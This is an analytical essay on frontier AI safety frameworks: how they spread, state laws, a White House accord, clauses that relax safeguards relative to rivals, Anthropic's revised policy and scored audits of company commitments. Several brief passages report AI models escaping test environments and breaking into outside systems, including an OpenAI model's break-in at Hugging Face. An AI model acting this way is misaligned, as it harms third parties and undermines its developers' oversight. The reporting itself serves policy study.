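Thresholds that sound alike can be quite different in practice. Several companies ask whether a model would help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's,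 even if both companies ran the same tests.

### From company policy to law

Legislators made the voluntary practice a legal requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers events up to June 2026 and compares nine texts: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal for legislators by Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. California and New York have enacted such laws, and Illinois has approved one.

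The bills that succeeded were close to what companies were already doing. An earlier Californian bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as developers, and required a way to shut a model down completely. Industry fought it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has a shutdown requirement. Legislators put compulsory outside evaluation into drafts of Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act but removed it before the governors signed, while Illinois kept it.

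CSIS calls this a "coevolution" of governments and companies. Anthropic published its proposal to influence the main state bills while legislators were debating them. Legislators therefore partly copied the companies, and companies that had no framework will now have to write one that follows the law. A newcomer may publish a framework only to obey the law and still end up with one much like its competitors'.

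Legal requirements could reduce decoupling, the gap between policy and practice. California requires large developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, so a company that ignores its own policy breaks the law. But the developer still defines and assesses its own thresholds, and it can lower its legal risk by promising less. The EU's code is more demanding about thresholds. It requires, in a passage METR quotes, that at least one risk tier lie beyond what the model can already do. The code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, whereas the US bills focus on disasters that kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

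### The race to the top, and Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic had hoped for much of this. It expected that announcing its policy would encourage other companies to introduce their own. Such policies might then become a voluntary industry standard, and eventually the basis for laws. Competition that gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them is called a race to the top.

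When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to add the required safeguards and also to use its test results to persuade competitors and governments to act too. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that by then everyone would see the danger clearly enough to cooperate.

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic judged that the first part had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and governments began to require frameworks. Some companies also introduced automated filters for content related to biological weapons, similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic also credited the policy with changing its own behaviour, since it had to develop more accurate filters to meet its own standard, which it activated for the relevant models in May 2025.

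The hoped-for consensus about risk mostly didn't form. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking competitors to do the same.

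The later safeguards also proved difficult. Anthropic cites a RAND report stating that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The federal government had also been slow to act on safety. In response, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

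Anthropic was assessing its own influence here, and it has an interest in being seen to have led the industry. "A few months" understates how long Google DeepMind took. The review doesn't name the companies that introduced similar classifiers or give dates, and any developer whose models became equally good at biology would have had its own reason to build them. But if even some of those companies were following Anthropic, that matters more than the spread of the frameworks, because a classifier can stop someone from getting dangerous help, while a framework is a promise to have such safeguards when they're needed.

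The failure to reach consensus also shows that companies can copy the idea of a threshold without agreeing on when a model has crossed it, particularly if they use different baselines. Having more companies adopt thresholds won't resolve that disagreement, although better tests might.

### How much of the spread was copying?

Given the dates, Anthropic can't have copied OpenAI's framework, and California's and New York's laws can't have caused the twelve frameworks that METR had found by March 2025. But the dates don't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. METR had already introduced the idea, and governments had agreed on the need for "risk-based policies" at Bletchley Park about six weeks before OpenAI published its framework. OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, METR, governments or its own worries about its models.

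Government pressure explains the timing of the later frameworks better than rivalry does. If companies had mainly been following their competitors, the frameworks would probably have appeared gradually, not in a rush around the Paris summit. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that hadn't signed, aren't on the list. That comparison is weak, though, because Chinese companies also face different customers and regulators. Signing was also voluntary, so some companies may have signed because their competitors did.

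But a deadline doesn't explain why the frameworks' wording is so similar. Microsoft's framework sorts each "tracked capability" into low, medium, high or critical risk. OpenAI's first framework had "tracked risk categories" with the same four levels. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". Arbitrary similarities like these are better evidence of copying than sensible ones. Two companies worried about the same pathogen will both test for it, but they don't need to use the same labels.

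Even this evidence can be explained without competitive copying. Security specialists have long used the same four words to grade software flaws, and Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon may also have done their own threat analysis even if they borrowed the labels.

The results of the visibility test fit matching reasonably well. Competitors and buyers can easily see a published framework, and the most common elements include promises that are easy to write, such as updating the policy. Commitments to halt development or to test thoroughly are less common, but demanding promises would probably be rarer whatever the companies' motives were.

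Some frameworks also fit the company that wrote them. Magic promised to run detailed tests before releasing advanced coding models, and Nvidia varies its risk categories according to what a model can do, what it is for and how independently it acts. If a company adopts a framework long before its models are dangerous, that is not a sign of imitation, though it might be for other safeguards. These policies are supposed to come early, because they set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous.

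Changes since March 2025 are harder to explain by simple matching. In March, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion and Google DeepMind's didn't. By December, OpenAI had removed it and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. Matching should have made their lists more alike, but on this point the two companies reversed positions. Anthropic did move towards its rivals on cyber operations, which were missing from its entry in METR's March table and present in December. It could have been matching them, or responding to models that were rapidly getting better at hacking.

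The most plausible account is that METR and Anthropic supplied most of the design and governments set the deadline. Companies then copied the outline more closely than the contents. Publication dates can't show how much each influence mattered, but internal drafts and emails might. It might also help to find a company that published a framework without advice from METR or pressure from any government, though none of the twelve is clearly such a case.

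### The White House accord

Reporters found out who wrote the text of one recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea for the pledge came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, then with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also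 helped shape the text. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

If this account is right, six competitors adopted the same measures on the same day because one of them wrote a draft and persuaded the others to sign. A reader couldn't learn this from the signing dates alone.

Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits". The wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and the summary by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, give the layers as follows:

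1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
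3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that supervises the other three layers. Staff who run the controls report to it, as do the auditors inside and outside the company, and it must see that any problems get fixed.

Only the first layer acts on the models. The other three check the first, or check the people who check it, so someone who gets past the first layer's controls doesn't face three more barriers. A company's accounts are handled in much the same way, with bookkeepers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee.

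Oversight can still improve protection, because an auditor who finds a broken filter can get it repaired. But a control can work as intended and address the wrong threat. In the invented hospital example, Supplier A's filters could pass this kind of audit while most of the fraudster's emails got through.

At least one part of the accord, the clause on hacking, responds to a specific danger. Mascellino reported that before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Companies that shared this problem had good reason to agree to the clause, whoever drafted it. The accord also calls on companies to build trust with customers and the public, which is a commercial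 reason for safety.

Much of the rest of the accord was familiar. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised to. In METR's December 2025 table, all six signatories already had provisions for accountability. The accord set no penalties and, at first, no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed it was only "a start".

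Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Signing is a poor guide to which companies have the fuller frameworks. By December 2025, Microsoft's framework had all nine of METR's elements and Amazon's had eight, compared with six for xAI's and five for Nvidia's.

The signatories agreed to the deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review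 compliance.

As Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are to cover "critical areas", but the companies and the task force had not yet fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on one by Semafor. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor on time and still have another month to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine.

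## Policies that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

Several safety frameworks address the case where a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without the strict safeguards a company has promised. The company can then relax its own safeguards if keeping them would no longer make the world much safer.

The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose the models already on the market create a 10% chance of some disaster, and one more model would raise the total to 10.5%. The new model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. A developer could measure this against human experts, the tools of an earlier year or its own previous model. If it uses a competitor's current model as the baseline, two equally dangerous models can each appear to add almost no risk compared with the other.

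*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

### How the wording changed

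| Company | Date | What the framework allowed if rivals had weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
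| OpenAI | December 2023 | Nothing |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if a rival's model had high or critical capability without comparable ones, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Making its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Lowering security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |

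All three companies added or broadened such a clause between October 2024 and April 2025. The timing suggests copying, but the companies also had a common adviser, METR, which had recommended an escape clause when it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, quotes the recommendation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In METR's version, a developer could carry on if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

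The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most conditions. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim to be more protective. Fortune (2025), reporting criticism of the clause, quoted a one-sentence version in which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", without any of these conditions. Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser because it let the company act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and it included no promise to stay more protective than that rival.

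Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause is narrower and easier to defend because it concerns the theft of model weights. Attackers gain little by stealing a model if they can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice seems to let companies make this comparison for security, but that it's less clear whether they can use it to justify weaker safeguards of other kinds.

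At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the comparison comes earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally capable models, neither is critical. A company with a rule like this never has to announce that it has lowered its safeguards, because the threshold moves up as competitors' models improve. Amazon is the weakest example of the six, because it compares its models with public research and existing tools, such as internet search.

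OpenAI's clause is probably still in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It later announced that it would revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the framework in September to rate a model called Astra as critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. Google DeepMind's current framework is version 3.1, dated April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two main changes were to track some risks earlier and to raise security against misuse, and neither concerns competitors. Anthropic replaced its clause with a different arrangement in February 2026.

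### Checking that it is safe to relax

The case for these clauses has some merit. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes block legitimate users, and one company's filter may stop nobody if anyone who wants help with a weapon can easily get it elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that a company relying on this argument has to establish that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how a company would establish this.

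Developers have trouble judging what even their own models can do, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outsider usually knows less than the developer, and may have to rely on test scores the developer chose to publish. Rivals can cooperate, though, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tested each other's models in 2025.

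Comparing safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some of them secret, and two different techniques may work equally well. A company could show that a rival's filter is imperfect by breaking it, but its own filter is imperfect too, so to compare them it would have to measure how hard each one is to break. Williams and colleagues found that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

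Both checks are much easier if the rival has published its model's weights, because anyone can then test the model and run it without the developer's filters. They are hardest for closed models, which only the developer can fully inspect. In either case, the company doing the checking stands to save money if it concludes that it can weaken its own safeguards.

### How total risk can rise anyway

Whether relaxing safeguards would add to the total risk depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the total stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. Some attackers may know only the most famous chatbot, and could succeed with it if its developer relaxed its safeguards. Switching from a chatbot to a downloadable model can also take hardware and skill. Williams and colleagues thought attackers would probably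 gain from using both models, because they could combine the models' different strengths.

A safeguard against accidents still protects a company's own users when a rival lacks one, and it prevents more harm when the company has more users. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million by giving bad medical advice, and a safeguard cuts this to one in ten million. A small company with 10 million users has no safeguard and causes 10 cases. A large one with 90 million users has the safeguard and causes 9. If the large company drops its safeguard to match the small one, it will cause 90 cases, and the total will rise from 19 to 100.

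Each additional unsafe model also makes loss of control over an AI system more likely. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The outcome could be worse if escaped models shared code or strategies.

Even small increases in accepted risk compound. Suppose six companies in turn each accept 5% more risk than the level they find. If the original level is 100, the sixth company accepts about 134 (100 × 1.05⁶), a rise of 34%, although no company added more than 5%. A second round would bring the rise to 80%. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If everyone had to keep the total within 5% of the original 100, the first company would use up the whole allowance. OpenAI measures some capabilities against the tools of 2021, but the baseline in its clause about rivals changes as the market does.

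OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would stop it from undercutting that rival, but not from weakening its safeguards when the rival did. If every company made the same promise, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the least careful developer, and weaken their safeguards again each time it did. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

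The law may discourage some companies from using these clauses, because a company that installed a safeguard against a known danger and then removed it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses permit but do not describe any case of a company invoking one.

### What Anthropic separated in February 2026

Anthropic's old policy committed the company to strong safeguards but let it lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises less and will add stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes the two groups of measures that the new policy separates.

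Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep at least its existing filters, access controls and security for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it intends to reach but doesn't treat as "hard commitments".

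Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry, as is a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Later versions, up to 3.4, haven't restored that language, though Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause.

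Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards because it didn't expect its rivals to match them. This isn't downward matching in the strict sense, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and wasn't following a rival that had just weakened its own.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and the cost is comparable. It will need to evaluate the rival's safeguards for this too, but wrongly copying a safeguard would waste money, which is less dangerous than exposing people to harm by wrongly dropping one.

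The policy still allows Anthropic to consider marginal risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. This is a stronger check than the old clause had, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky argued that the old policy had set goals Anthropic couldn't reach. It implied that Anthropic would protect its model weights from state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

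He also thought a pause by one company would achieve little. He expected some competitors not far behind to treat it as an opportunity. Governments might not treat it as a warning, since test results as ambiguous as Anthropic's would convince few people of the danger, and a company that paused because of them might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that a strict promise can discourage honesty in the tests that are supposed to trigger it. If Anthropic concluded that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down, at great commercial cost. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic should find it easier to report a high risk if doing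 so doesn't oblige it to stop.

A critic could use the same facts against Karnofsky, since Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. He replied that he had wanted the change for about a year, and that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and said he had always regarded the first policy as a draft to improve on.

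### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it wouldn't do than to keep a promise it would abandon under pressure. Keeping the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when that was false. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover models that the public can't use.

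They also had substantial objections. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, for instance, without needing its rivals to do the same.

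Critics who say Anthropic broke a promise have good evidence from its own words. It had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy had an escape clause, but in 2023 the clause covered only extreme emergencies, and Anthropic put the broader 2024 version in a footnote. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, agree that the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

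In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Their criticism doesn't depend on whether Anthropic broke a promise to pause.

### Slowing down without waiting for rivals

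In the months after Anthropic's change, the visible changes at its two closest rivals strengthened safeguards. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks in April. After the Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began monitoring more of its models' activity, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

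Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause was short, and the break-in gave it a strong reason to act whatever its policy required. But OpenAI also cited its own critical threshold, so the framework may have contributed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic didn't make the pause conditional on a rival doing the same. In the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development but argued for slowing down. The announcement came soon after the Future of Life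 Institute's criticism, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so concern for its reputation may have played a part.

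## Scored audits of what companies promised

A pause in releases is easy to notice, but most safety promises concern what happens inside a company. Researchers have tried to check these promises by breaking them into items and scoring each company on every item. The scores can be used to estimate how far companies have copied one another's best practices, but most of them measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does.

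### Eight commitments to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it met. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

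On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple met the fewest, with 13%. Some indicators were far more popular than others:

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Reports the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
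| Offers bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws | 4 |
| Shares non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 2, one of them by default |

Any seller would describe what its product can do. The point for joining a forum was also easy to earn, since all sixteen companies had joined a consortium set up by NIST. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models.

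The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The association publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so it may help practices spread among its members. But membership could earn a company points on two indicators. The members also include most of the leading developers, which have more dangerous models and more staff to write about them.

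### Neglected, or kept secret?

Wang and colleagues put the average score for protecting model weights at 17% in one place and 23% in another. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, awarded by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. If Palantir gets zero, the average is 17% and 11 of the 16 companies have no points. Watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, averaged 92%, but the researchers also gave automatic full marks to companies whose models don't produce sound or images. The eight companies whose models do averaged 84%, which is still well above the weight security score, though by less than the 92% average suggests.

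Companies may neglect safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may have those safeguards and not disclose them, since their promise to protect their weights didn't include publishing how they do it.

Nvidia is a good example of why secrecy is plausible. It offers customers services related to detecting insider threats, but it scored zero because it doesn't clearly disclose whether it does the same itself. It would be surprising if it did nothing. Meta also scored zero, although it was giving away the weights of its leading models at the time and so had less to protect. (The commitment still covered models it hadn't released.)

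Secrecy can't fully explain the low scores, though. Companies have to advertise bug bounties, yet the commitment on them averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero on it. Some companies also safely disclosed details about weight security. Anthropic mentioned an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI described the service it uses to control access to weights.

The neglect reading doesn't easily explain the bounties either, because if visibility drove adoption, most companies should have had one. Perhaps they don't want outsiders looking for flaws. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies' policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action.

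A better test is to compare two things that companies would have to publish anyway. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. That fits the idea that companies publish what helps sell the product, although evaluations also cost more than a description of features. Secrecy probably accounts for many of the zeros on weight security, so the 17% average is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal.

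### Twelve frameworks and a peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, set a much harder test. They compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Phrases like "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. The researchers gave more weight to more important criteria and considered only the frameworks, not the companies' other publications.

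Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues measured the companies against industries with decades of practice. The White House study had used yes-or-no questions drawn from promises the companies had chosen to make, so these figures don't mean that companies had become worse since then.

Their most useful figure for studying imitation is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any competitor on every criterion. Two of the criteria, applied to two companies, show how it works. One asks whether a board committee oversees risk, and the other asks whether an executive has special responsibility for it. If both count equally, the calculation is:

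| | Board committee | Executive risk officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

Neither company scores close to 82.5%, but each could reach it by copying the other. Across all twelve companies and 65 criteria, the highest score a company could reach by copying the others is 54%.

Companies would all have scored 54% if they had fully copied each other's best practices. The median company scored a third of that, and even Anthropic was 20 points short of 54%. Yet METR had found 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%, in the same twelve companies' frameworks. This suggests that companies have copied the document and its headings much more widely than the demanding commitments under those headings.

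For example, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, by METR's count, but Stelling and colleagues' scores for the security measures they describe range from 74% to 0%. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on these measures and names specific encryption standards. xAI's scored 0% because it stated only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

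The ceiling also shows the limits of copying. The median company is 82 points short of full marks, and perfect copying would still leave it 46 points short, because no framework has earned those points. For instance, no framework scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

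### Other reasons for the gap

Part of the 36-point gap may come from how the ceiling is calculated. It uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so both good practices and lucky scores raise it. Suppose all twelve frameworks were equally good, but the scorers' judgment varied so much that each criterion came out at 10%, 25% or 50% at random. The average company would score about 28%, but the ceiling would be almost 50%, because at least one of the twelve would nearly always get the top score. The real scores are surely less random, since two further researchers reviewed them all for consistency, but some of the gap could exist even if companies had copied each other completely.

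Some of the best commitments may also have been easy for companies to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leading developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict safeguards without expecting to need them soon, but a leading developer may have to keep the same promise next year. In California, a leading developer also faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

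The gap is largest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. This is odd if companies copy whatever is easy to copy, because banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, whereas the industry may still have to invent good practices for risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39%. Companies may be slower to adopt good governance because it takes power away from the people who would have to introduce it. A chief executive can approve a longer list of filters without giving anyone else the right to stop a release. Or companies such as Microsoft and Amazon may have strong oversight that they didn't describe in these documents.

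### Threat analysis without safeguards, and the reverse

Stelling and colleagues scored companies separately on identifying risks and treating them, and some did much better on one than the other. Microsoft got 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them. xAI got 22% for identifying risks, partly because it published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, the only such account in any of the frameworks. But it got 5% for treating them, the lowest score of all.

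Microsoft's pattern is what we'd expect from a company that adopts safeguards without asking what they are for, though Microsoft may keep its threat analysis private. xAI's pattern shows that a company can describe a threat well and still say little about how it will stop that threat.

One criterion is whether the company explains why its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable once a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gave reasons for linking particular levels of security to particular dangers. Half of the companies scored 10% or less. Readers of most frameworks therefore can't tell whether a safeguard came from an analysis or was copied from someone else's list.

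### The signatories with nothing to score

The median score of 18% covers only companies that published a framework. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, Stelling and colleagues name six that never published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If all six counted as zero, the median would fall to 13.5%.

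The pressure to match was evidently not strong enough to make these companies produce even a document. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026. Both are among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Grades from a panel

The newest edition of the Index, from July 2026, uses 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. It relies less on counting than the other two studies. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June, including test results and news reports, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

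| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The worst results were for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. Reviewers also criticized the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause, and worried that rules letting companies match competitors' weaker safeguards would encourage a race to the bottom.

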